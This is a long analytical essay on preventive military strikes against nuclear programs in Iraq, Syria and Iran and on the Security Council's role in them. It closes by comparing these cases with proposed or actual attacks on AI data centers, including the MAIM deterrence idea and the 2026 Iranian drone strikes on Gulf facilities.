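As a result, the IAEA said in its November report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared ...". It does not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether there is uranium in it, and says it is "increasingly concerned". None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything, as the Iranian news site Tabnak pointed out.

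Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA also accepted that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation". Iran had gone further in a letter of 3 November, writing that the conditions for normal inspections did not exist because Trump was still openly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities.

Iran and its attackers share the blame for the loss of inspections. The strikes set it off and made the bombed sites too dangerous to enter for some time. But Iran chose to keep inspectors out of places that the 2025 bombing had not touched, and it withheld information it could have sent by letter. It had already begun reducing access in 2021, when it closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Israel and the United States had good reason to expect Iran's reaction. By bombing sites under inspection, they accepted the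 risk that the inspections would end, and they did so without first securing the uranium.

### Do strikes teach states to hide or to leave the treaty?

There is fairly good evidence that preventive strikes lead states to hide their nuclear programs, but hardly any that strikes lead them to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as critics also often say.

Iraq hid its program after 1981, and first-hand accounts describe its leaders deciding to do so. According to Reiter, North Korea and Iran also learned from Osirak to scatter and conceal their facilities. Iran's plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, fits that pattern.

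Some of this secrecy would have happened without the threat of strikes, because a government that wants a secret bomb has to hide the work from inspectors anyway. Syria hid its reactor from the start, and fear of either Israel or the IAEA would explain that. Hiding is also expensive. Iraq's secret program was huge and wasteful, and had not produced a weapon after ten years. Driving a program into secrecy can therefore help the attacker by slowing it down, but the attacker will have much less warning if the program succeeds.

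A plant can be deep underground and still open to inspectors, as Fordow was. Fear of bombing alone gives a government a reason to build underground. It also has a reason to shut out inspectors if it decides that declaring a site won't protect it, or that the information will reach an attacker. Iran could easily have drawn that conclusion in 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants it had declared. It has since kept the location of the Isfahan plant secret.

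Iraq, Syria and Iran all stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after being bombed. Iraq stayed so that it could cheat more easily, and Syria stayed but refused to let inspectors return to the bombed site. During the June 2025 war, Iran's foreign ministry said that members of parliament were preparing a bill to withdraw, but Iran was still a member 17 months later. North Korea, the only country that has announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 without having been bombed.

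Iran has good reasons to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, and during that time Israel or the United States might treat it as proof that Iran was building a bomb. Leaving would also weaken Iran's best complaint, that nuclear-armed states attacked inspected sites in a country that belongs to the treaty. Iran already has much of what it would gain by leaving, since inspectors can visit only one of its facilities. Formal withdrawal would mainly remove its legal duty to let inspectors back in.

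Iran had spent years as a threshold state, able to build a bomb fairly quickly without having done so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that being close to a bomb might deter enemies but might also invite a preventive attack. Iran was attacked twice. Other governments could conclude that they should stay well away from the threshold, or that they should cross it quickly and in secret, as Chatham House fears when it points to North Korea's growing arsenal. It is much too early to say which lesson they have drawn, since it took the world ten years to find out what Saddam had learned from Osirak.

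## Does inaction by the Security Council lead states to strike?

People who defend the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran often blame the Security Council for them. They argue that if the Council enforced the nuclear rules, no government would have to do so alone.

Inaction by the Security Council could lead states to strike in two ways. They may strike after the Council has failed to deal with a case, or they may expect it to fail and strike without ever asking it to act. Dates are enough to test the first claim, but the second depends on what leaders believed, which is harder to find out and easy to invent afterwards.

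### Had the Council already failed?

Israel struck Osirak in 1981 and Al Kibar in 2007 without first going to the Security Council or the IAEA, according to Brookings' *Iran*. The Council had no complaint about Osirak to act on, and even the IAEA did not know about Al Kibar. The Council can hardly have failed to deal with either reactor when nobody had asked it to.

Iran is a harder case because the Council had acted, imposing sanctions from 2006 and lifting them under the 2015 deal. The deal began to break down when the United States left it in 2018, which was not the Council's decision. That makes it harder to see Iran's return to high-level enrichment by 2025 as a failure of the Council's action.

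Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, only a day after the IAEA Board made its finding. The Board had held back the referral, and France, Germany and the UK could still use snapback, the one enforcement tool that a veto could not block. Those three governments used it that August.

UN sanctions on Iran had been back in place for five months when the February 2026 attack began. A defender of the attack could fairly object that Russia and China refused to apply them, but that is a complaint about weak enforcement, not inaction. Five months is also a short time in which to judge whether sanctions are working.

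The first claim fits Iraq in the 1990s better, after the Council had ordered Saddam Hussein to give up his weapons programs and admit inspectors. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes two attacks from that period. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspections. In December 1998 the United States and the UK bombed Iraq again, though they appear to have hit only one site relevant to its nuclear program. The Council passed no new authorization for either attack, and Russia and China objected to the second.

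Both attacks came after Iraq had defied the Council and the Council had not agreed on a response. Yet the Council had done more about Iraq than about any other country, including imposing an almost total trade embargo. These attacks show that a state may strike when the Council stops short of force, even if the Council has taken nearly every other measure.

### Did the attackers expect it to fail?

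The best evidence comes from 2007. Abrams recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* that George W. Bush chose a diplomatic plan for the reactor at Al Kibar, under which the United States would demand action from the Security Council if Syria refused inspections. Ehud Olmert decided to bomb the reactor after Bush told him of this choice, according to Keinon in *Abrams*.

Israel objected mainly because of time, since the reactor was only a few months from being "hot", as Abrams puts it, so the objection does not prove that Israel expected a veto. Even a Council without vetoes might not have acted in time, because it would first have had to wait for inspectors and for Syria's answer.

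Other motives for striking had nothing to do with the Council. Abrams told Keinon that he had wanted Israel to rebuild its deterrence by destroying the reactor. Brookings says that Israel acted in both 1981 and 2007 to protect its "alleged nuclear monopoly". A government with either motive might prefer to do the bombing itself even if the Council were willing to act.

Israel had reason to doubt the Council in 1981 too, because the Soviet Union, a major arms supplier to Iraq, had a veto. But Israel's ambassador did not say in his speech that Israel had considered asking the Council to act and decided against it.

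In 2025, the timing of Israel's strikes depended on Iran's air defences and on the American talks with Iran. Israel also feared that Washington might accept a deal that let Iran keep some enrichment. A more active Security Council would not have removed that fear, and might even have endorsed such a deal, as it endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement.

So the second claim is plausible but unproven. Israel clearly distrusted international enforcement, but no published account shows that an Israeli government would have held back if it had expected the Council to act.

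### When the Council stalled and nobody struck

Inaction by the Council is not enough to cause a strike. No state bombed North Korea's nuclear program, although the Council did little to stop it. The IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993, after it refused a special inspection and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Council responded with a resolution that contained no sanctions. The Board referred North Korea again in February 2003, but the Council passed no resolution on it until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test.

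South Korea considered raiding North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon as early as 1991, and the United States seriously considered bombing North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then the defense secretary, later wrote that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the nuclear program. It held back partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, Fuhrmann writes. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The United States and North Korea instead signed the Agreed Framework, which paused the program for several years.

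Israel did not strike Iran around 2010–12, which is also evidence against the claim. The Council passed a round of sanctions in June 2010. A year later, Hibbs thought that Iran's weapons research made a strong case for Council action, and that the threat might convince even Russia and China. But the Council passed no more sanctions, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

By early 2012 the Israeli military was planning an attack on Iran, according to Twin Cities PBS's *Remaking the Middle East*. In March, Benjamin Netanyahu said that "none of us can afford to wait much longer". But his cabinet and intelligence agencies were divided, and Israel did not attack. Tamir Pardo, the head of the Mossad, had argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence.

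The United States had imposed its own heavy sanctions on Iran and was running secret cyber operations against the country's nuclear program. These gave Israel a reason to wait that did not depend on the Council. The case therefore shows that some enforcement can come from outside the Council, not that enforcement is irrelevant to decisions to strike.

| Case | What the Council had done | What happened |
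|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Nothing; nobody had asked it to act against the reactor | Israel struck |
| Iraq, 1993 and 1998 | Ordered disarmament and inspections; imposed an embargo | The United States struck, with the UK in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Passed a resolution without sanctions | The United States considered a strike, then made a deal |
| North Korea, 2003–06 | Passed no resolution for three years after the second referral | Nobody struck; North Korea tested a bomb |
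| Al Kibar, 2007 | Nothing; it had received no report of the reactor | Israel struck |
| Iran, 2010–12 | Imposed sanctions, with no new round after June 2010 | Israel planned a strike but held back |
| Iran, June 2025 | Lifted sanctions under the 2015 deal; snapback still available | Israel struck, then the United States |
| Iran, February 2026 | Sanctions back in force since September 2025 | Israel and the United States struck |

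The table shows no clear link between how much the Council had done and whether anyone attacked. Eight rows are too few to rule out a modest effect, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that inaction by itself leads states to strike.

Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* concludes that most states do not turn to force when diplomacy fails, especially once the attacks that observers attribute to Israel are set aside. It lists 70 known operations against nuclear programs between 1940 and 2023, including sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations as well as air strikes. The number has risen recently, with 15 operations in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, and some of the recent cases are cyberattacks on countries that already have nuclear weapons.

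### What makes an attack more likely?

The 2010 study by Fuhrmann and Kreps is the most systematic attempt to answer this question. They collected data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet member had approved it but it never took place, had asked another country to help with it, or had argued for it in private. They then tested statistically what set these cases apart.

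"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or consider it, when they felt highly threatened by the prospect of the other country getting a bomb. They were more likely to feel this way if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. The study found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks.

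The estimated effect of past violent conflict was nearly three times its standard error (2.845 against 1.006), so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020 another team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis on the original data and got the same result. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether other reasonable choices about the data would change the result.

None of these factors measures what the Council did about a nuclear program, or what anyone expected it to do, so the study can't show that Council inaction has no effect. It does offer a different explanation for who strikes whom, and that explanation fits later cases reasonably well.

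#### Perceived threat

Fuhrmann contrasts Iraq, whose nuclear program Israel bombed, with Algeria, whose nuclear plants Israel left alone. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons and was unfriendly to Israel, but it had never fought a major war against Israel, whereas Iraq had fought it in 1948 and 1973. The Council had not acted against either program, so its inaction can't explain why Israel bombed only Iraq's.

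A history of fighting also helps explain why Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and not in 2012. The two countries had never openly exchanged fire by 2012, but they had done so twice by June 2025. Israel's attack on Syria fits the same pattern, since the two had fought several wars. But many pairs of countries with a history of fighting and an autocratic government never bombed each other's reactors, so these factors are better for ruling out attacks than for predicting them.

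The finding about autocracies also needs some caution. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, while democracies such as Australia, Britain and France built or considered building bombs without being attacked. But those three were American allies, and an alliance protects a country from attack whatever its form of government.

Leaders facing the same threat can judge it differently. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark uses archives to compare American presidents and Israeli prime ministers, and finds that their own beliefs explain who prefers preventive force. According to a review published by ISSF, she thinks leaders hold these beliefs before they take office. In 2007 Bush and Olmert looked at the same evidence about Al Kibar and could turn to the same Security Council, but only Olmert chose to strike, though Israel was also much closer to the reactor.

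#### Military feasibility

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site to destroy. Iran in 2012 had at least half a dozen, some of them hardened, so Fuhrmann thought an attack there was much less likely to succeed.

Israel worked for years on how to attack Iran's nuclear program. By mid-2023 it had identified hundreds of potential targets in Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. In September 2024 its special forces successfully attacked an underground site in Syria. After Iran fired around 200 ballistic missiles at Israel that October, Israeli leaders seriously considered attacking the nuclear program, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the air force was more confident than ever that it could do so. These changes fit the timing of the 2025 attack far better than anything that happened at the Security Council.

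#### Fear of retaliation

The statistical result that the threat of retaliation does not deter attackers is surprising, because individual cases suggest that it sometimes does. The threat weighed on American decisions about North Korea. It also once deterred Israel, according to the title of Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025). Ynetnews noted that Netanyahu ordered the destruction of Iran's program after Israel had killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah. By then, the threat of retaliation from Lebanon had shrunk.

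The way the study counted cases may explain part of the difference. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a plan in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called off the raid at the last minute. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". Because the study groups serious plans with actual attacks, India counts as a case whether or not it struck, and the data don't show the effect of the fear that stopped the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps may therefore be right about which governments start planning strikes, even if the risk of retaliation and condemnation affects which of them carry those plans out.

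### A worked example

A simple model shows how these causes fit together. The numbers are invented and serve only to make the reasoning clear.

Suppose a government believes that its rival will get a bomb with probability 0.6 if nobody intervenes. Action by the Council would reduce that probability to 0.3, and a strike would reduce it to 0.35. On an arbitrary scale, the government rates the harm it would suffer from the rival's bomb at 100 and the harm from a strike, in lost aircraft, retaliation and diplomatic trouble, at 15. Let *q* be the probability that the Council acts.

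If the government waits, its expected cost is:

100 × [0.6 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q*] = 60 − 30*q*

If it strikes, its expected cost is:

15 + 100 × 0.35 = 50

A government expects to lose less by striking when 60 − 30*q* is more than 50, so it strikes if *q*, the chance that the Council acts, is below one third. It would strike if it put that chance at 20% and wait if it put it at 40%. In this case, the expectation of Council inaction does cause the strike.

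Suppose a strike would harden the rival's resolve, as it seems to have done in Iraq, so that the probability of a bomb falls only to 0.5. The expected loss is then 15 + 50 = 65 from striking and at most 60 from waiting, so the state does better to wait even if the Council is certain to do nothing.

Other changes to the numbers matter just as much:

| Change to the example | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Striking pays if |
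|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 30*q* | 50 | *q* is below 1/3 |
| The strike cuts the risk only to 0.5 | 60 − 30*q* | 65 | Never |
| The government fears the bomb twice as much (200) | 120 − 60*q* | 85 | *q* is below about 0.58 |
| Retaliation doubles the cost of a strike (30) | 60 − 30*q* | 65 | Never |
| Council action cuts the risk only to 0.5 | 60 − 10*q* | 50 | *q* is below 1 |
| A veto spares the striker a penalty of 5 | 60 − 30*q* | 45 | *q* is below 1/2 |

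The row on retaliation resembles North Korea, where the Council's inaction made little difference because the risk of retaliation made a strike look too dangerous. The row on weak Council action resembles Iran in February 2026. The Council had restored sanctions, but a government that expected little from them would strike unless it was certain of further action, and even then striking and waiting would be equally attractive. The Council's behaviour affects whether a state strikes only when the other considerations are fairly evenly balanced.

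The results depend on the government's beliefs, which may be wrong. A leader who expects a strike to cut the risk to 0.35 will order it, even if the true figure is 0.5 and the strike leaves the country worse off.

The example also leaves out time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a formal model in which a state without a deal watches its rival's program and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Because it sees the program imperfectly, it may attack too late or by mistake. Sobek, Foster and Robison similarly found that the risk of conflict rises as a country gets closer to a bomb. A government in this position will care whether the Council can act within months, and a promise of action in two years will not reassure it. It may also be more likely to misjudge its rival's progress if inspectors have lost access, as they had in much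 of Iran by February 2026.

The threat of a strike can also lead to diplomacy. In a second paper, Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a nuclear program is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. The Agreed Framework came after Washington had considered bombing North Korea, and in 2013 the Council acted on Syria's chemical weapons while the United States was threatening air strikes. The Council may be most active in the cases where an attack is most likely, which makes its effect harder to measure.

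### How a veto protects the striker

A Security Council veto can protect a country that bombs another's nuclear program, which makes a strike less risky for the attacker. Critics of the Council usually focus on vetoes that protect the country with the program, as Russia and China have protected Iran.

Suppose 5 of the 15 units a strike costs are penalties the Council would impose on the attacker. If an ally's veto removes them, the total cost of striking falls from 50 to 45, and the government will strike whenever it thinks the Council's chance of acting against its rival is below one half, rather than one third. If the penalties were instead 10 units higher than in the original example, striking would cost 60 and gain the government nothing, even if the Council ignored the rival completely.

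In 1981, the prospect of an American veto protected Israel by keeping sanctions out of Resolution 487. In 2025 and 2026, the United States was also an attacker and could veto any penalty for either country. Monash Lens calls Donald Trump's return to office "pivotal" for Netanyahu, who approved the attack plan soon after the American election. It mentions coordination and fresh supplies of munitions, which probably mattered more to him than the veto, though the United States provided all three.

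Attackers can escape penalties even without a veto. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished plant at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, despite an IAEA resolution against such attacks, and the Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for it. Israel faced little criticism for bombing Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. In the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor*, Leonard Spector and Avner Cohen asked whether governments had tacitly endorsed that raid because they had seen the Council fail to halt Iran's program. They thought it too early to say. If governments did, the Council's failure over Iran helped to reduce the diplomatic consequences of striking Syria.

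Horschig finds that states behind covert attacks on nuclear programs have not faced significant repercussions either, and warns that this may encourage them. The lack of repercussions also limits what Fuhrmann and Kreps could learn about condemnation, because if attackers almost never face a serious penalty, past cases can't show how well one would deter them.

There is some evidence that outside pressure can restrain strikes when it comes from the right government. In 2007 Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor partly because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would "create severe blowback". In June 2025, after the ceasefire with Iran had begun, Israel was preparing another major bombing campaign in response to what it said were Iranian missiles. Michigan Public reported that Trump told Israel to stop, and it hit only a radar installation. The Security Council had met three times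 on the war and had shown less influence over Israel than Trump did that day.

Security Council vetoes protected both Iran and the states that attacked it. In the example, that would mean a *q* close to zero and a lower risk of punishment for striking, the combination most likely to make a government attack. Because both conditions were present, one cannot tell from the Iranian case how much of the decision to strike came from doubts about the Council and how much from confidence that nobody would punish the attackers.

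## Could AI projects be attacked in the same way?

Iran bombed commercial data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 to hurt the United States and its partners in a war. No government is publicly known to have bombed a data center to stop someone from building dangerous AI, but since 2023 several writers have argued that governments should be ready to do so, or that they will do so whether or not anyone approves. Much of their reasoning resembles Israel's case for bombing Osirak.

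### Two arguments for an attack

Companies train the most capable AI models in data centers, large buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips. In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone, called for an international agreement to halt this training. He wrote that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement continued (quoted in *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded). He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

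Vice objected that an air strike between the United States and China "would start a war, full stop". Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant for anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to state their intentions plainly, so that no government would build a forbidden data center thinking they were bluffing.

His proposal is closer to treaty enforcement than the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran were, because several states would agree on the rule before anyone broke it. But a country that never signed the agreement would not be bound by it, and bombing its data center without Security Council authorization would still be self-help.

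The other argument does not need a treaty at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, predicted that states would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, could let the state that controls it develop new weapons so fast that its rivals could no longer defend themselves, even with nuclear arms.
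2. If that state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished, whatever its owner promises.
4. If every government expects this, none will try to get there first.

The three authors named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Their main example of something worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The response would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. The authors thought physical attacks were unlikely, according to Roman Kutuzov, writing for the investor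 site Oninvest.

Under MAD, a state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM it acts first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Like the strikes on Iran, most such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Current law gives this argument little support, because building a dangerous capability is not an armed attack. They expect norms to adapt, as they did to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but 45 years of strikes on nuclear sites have not produced an accepted right to attack early.

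### The data centers that Iran hit

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage. Several large Emirati banks, payment firms and a delivery app reported disruptions.

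Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts work for the US military there. Fortune (2026) reported that the US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. But the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* notes that it is unclear whether the military used these particular buildings. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that classified government work stays in facilities on US soil, although some contractors' data may have been affected.

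Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the region's data centers serve its military as well as civilians. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations offered a broader motive, that Iran hit civilian infrastructure to show it could make the war more painful for its opponents. Both motives are plausible, and neither involves slowing AI development.

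The other side hit data centers too. On 11 March a strike damaged one in Tehran that was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) reports strikes on commercial data centers by both sides. Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society writes that on 31 March the Guards declared 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets" because they suspected the companies of helping US intelligence. In July Iranian state-linked media carried the Guards' claim that they had hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

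Kutuzov contrasts the Gulf strikes with the view in the MAIM paper that physical attacks were unlikely. The strikes show that a government will bomb data centers when it is already at war and the host country has no nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would bomb an American data center in peacetime because of an AI that might be training there.

### Nuclear plants and data centers as targets

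| | Nuclear program | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Large plants, usually; tunnels and small plants, often not | The building, yes; what the chips are doing, no |
| Can they measure a red line? | Enrichment and quantity, yes; the decision to build a bomb, no | There is no agreed measure |
| How many targets? | One main site in Iraq and in Syria; several in Iran | A limited number of very large sites, and hundreds of others that matter |
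| What survives an attack? | Uranium and know-how | Copies of the model and know-how |
| How long does rebuilding take? | Iraq and Syria never rebuilt their reactors; Iran is unknown | Unknown; the Amazon sites were still offline after six months |
| What harm could civilians suffer? | Radiation or toxic gas | Loss of banking, payments and stored data |
| Can the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Iraq, Syria and Iran could not | The United States and China could |

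#### Seeing the danger

Data centers are massive and hard to hide, as IT professor Mike Chapple pointed out in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The largest also give off a lot of heat. Their size and heat make them easier to find than Syria's reactor, which Israel identified only when it was nearly finished.

It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. The same building could be running a chatbot for the public or training a far more powerful model. AI has no equivalent of the surface samples that nuclear inspectors take.

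In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a hypothetical attack made by mistake. China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, American analysts wrongly conclude that it is about to pull ahead, and the United States attacks. Analysts could just as easily miss a real advance. Counting chips alone would not have revealed R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, because DeepSeek developed it with much less money and hardware than comparable American models required. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

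A red line for AI is also hard to define. For uranium, it can be set at a level of enrichment or at the amount needed for a bomb. In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis points out that AI developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they can keep improving it after training. Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a government could approach the line in small steps, none dramatic enough to justify an attack.

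The nuclear cases also involved guesswork. In 2025 there was little dispute about how much uranium Iran had, but Israel and the United States still had to guess at its intentions. A government considering a strike on an AI project would have to guess at the project's capabilities as well.

#### What a strike would destroy

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are very exposed to attack. The most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is also so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

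Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In an early critique of MAIM, he and two colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates this critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

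Part of the disagreement over whether AI projects could be attacked is about what the attack has to achieve. An attacker might need to disable only one site to interrupt a training run. To stop a large country from developing AI, it would have to disable every site that could take over the work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild what they lose, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites.

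Chapple explained that Amazon designs its services so that the loss of one data center hardly matters. But in the Emirates, drones knocked out two of Amazon's three separate zones, and the remaining one could not carry the load. Amazon told its customers to move to other parts of the world. A developer could also move a training run, but only if it could find enough spare chips. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they lose in wartime.

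The most important difference between the two kinds of target may be what survives an attack. Bombing probably left Iran's uranium intact, but Iran would have to dig it out, enrich it further and build a weapon around it. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy to many places and run wherever there are suitable chips. Bombs reliably destroy only the hardware. Even a developer that loses a data center halfway through training can return to the last saved version, as MIRI's essay notes.

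Because AI models can be copied, a rival could also steal one instead of bombing the project. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A theft would leave the American project running but shrink its lead, and a reply posted under their article says theft is arguably a form of maiming for this reason. Israel had no such option in 1981, because stealing Iraq's plans would not have made an Iraqi bomb less dangerous.

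Nobody knows how long a large AI data center would take to rebuild. Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That delay is a poor measure of how fast the United States or China could recover, because the war continued and Iran was threatening to hit the sites again.

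Still, a short delay could matter more in AI than in a nuclear program. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. The leading AI project could lose its lead if it were delayed by that long, while the same delay to an Iranian bomb would give diplomats a little more time. The victim would find it hard to believe that a rival had attacked out of concern for safety. If China said it had struck to prevent a catastrophe, Americans would doubt it because the strike had also helped China catch up.

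A strike on a data center would not spread radiation, but the facility may also serve hospitals, banks and government offices. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some of Amazon's customers lost their data for good. Supporters of MAIM propose putting AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing on ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Both measures would reduce the harm, but they would require a government to plan its industry to suit a potential attacker.

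### Attacking a country with nuclear weapons

Israel and the United States bombed nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These attacks are poor precedents for a strike between the leading AI powers, the United States and China, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The strikes that were never carried out, on North Korea in 1994 and Pakistan in the 1980s, are a better guide to whether AI projects could be attacked. If the fear of conventional war and condemnation helped to prevent those strikes, a government would have to be far more frightened to attack the Chinese or American mainland.

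Even a cyberattack risks escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended.

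The lower steps of MAIM are more believable, since states have already carried out cyberattacks against countries with nuclear weapons. But a defender could block those steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, "a dangerously unstable situation". Better computer security, which nearly everyone recommends for other reasons, would leave a frightened rival to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

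An air strike like the one on Osirak is easier to imagine against a smaller country without nuclear weapons that hosts a large data center, perhaps for a foreign company, as the Gulf states do. Iran could reach Amazon's data centers in the Emirates far more easily than anything in Virginia, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain could threaten nuclear retaliation. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, argued in June 2026 that the largest AI campuses would become high-value targets, and noted that new data center hubs were spreading, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

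### Would the threat make anyone stop?

MAIM is supposed to work without any bombing, because governments would hold back for fear of sabotage. The RAND critics doubt this. They write that a country that wants superintelligence loses about as much by giving up the project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well try.

Some invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 100, values giving up at 0, and would lose 5 if its rivals wrecked the project. Let *p* be the probability that sabotage succeeds. The expected value of racing is:

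100 × (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 100 − 105*p*

Racing is worth it unless *p*, the probability that sabotage succeeds, is above about 0.95. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage is unlikely to be nearly that reliable and would mostly cause delays. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, which probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached.

Rivals could add a wider punishment that lowers the government's payoff by another 50 if the sabotage succeeds. Racing is then worth 100 − 155*p*, which is negative once *p* is above about 0.65. MIRI's essay predicts that MAIM will need punishment of this kind, and warns that it makes uncontrolled escalation much more likely. Rivals could also make holding back more attractive. If a government that holds back still gets 40, for example from a share in safer AI, the threshold falls to about 0.57 without any extra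 punishment. Sabotage could then be less reliable and still deter racing, provided both sides like the deal.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it stops nobody. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows it down. It may also choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it builds up its defences and refuses to talk, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" that it is hostile.

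The last part of this reply is the weakest. Fear of bombing was reason enough for Iran to bury its plant at Fordow. Similarly, a company that protects its data center against sabotage may be planning a bid for dominance, or may only be worried about sabotage. The threat of attack produces the behaviour that is supposed to confirm the rival's bad intentions.

The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take to reach superintelligence. It might take only days or weeks, according to MIRI's essay, which would be too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Even if they are right, states would have to detect the recursion early, and the evidence would have to convince their leaders that stopping it was worth risking a war.

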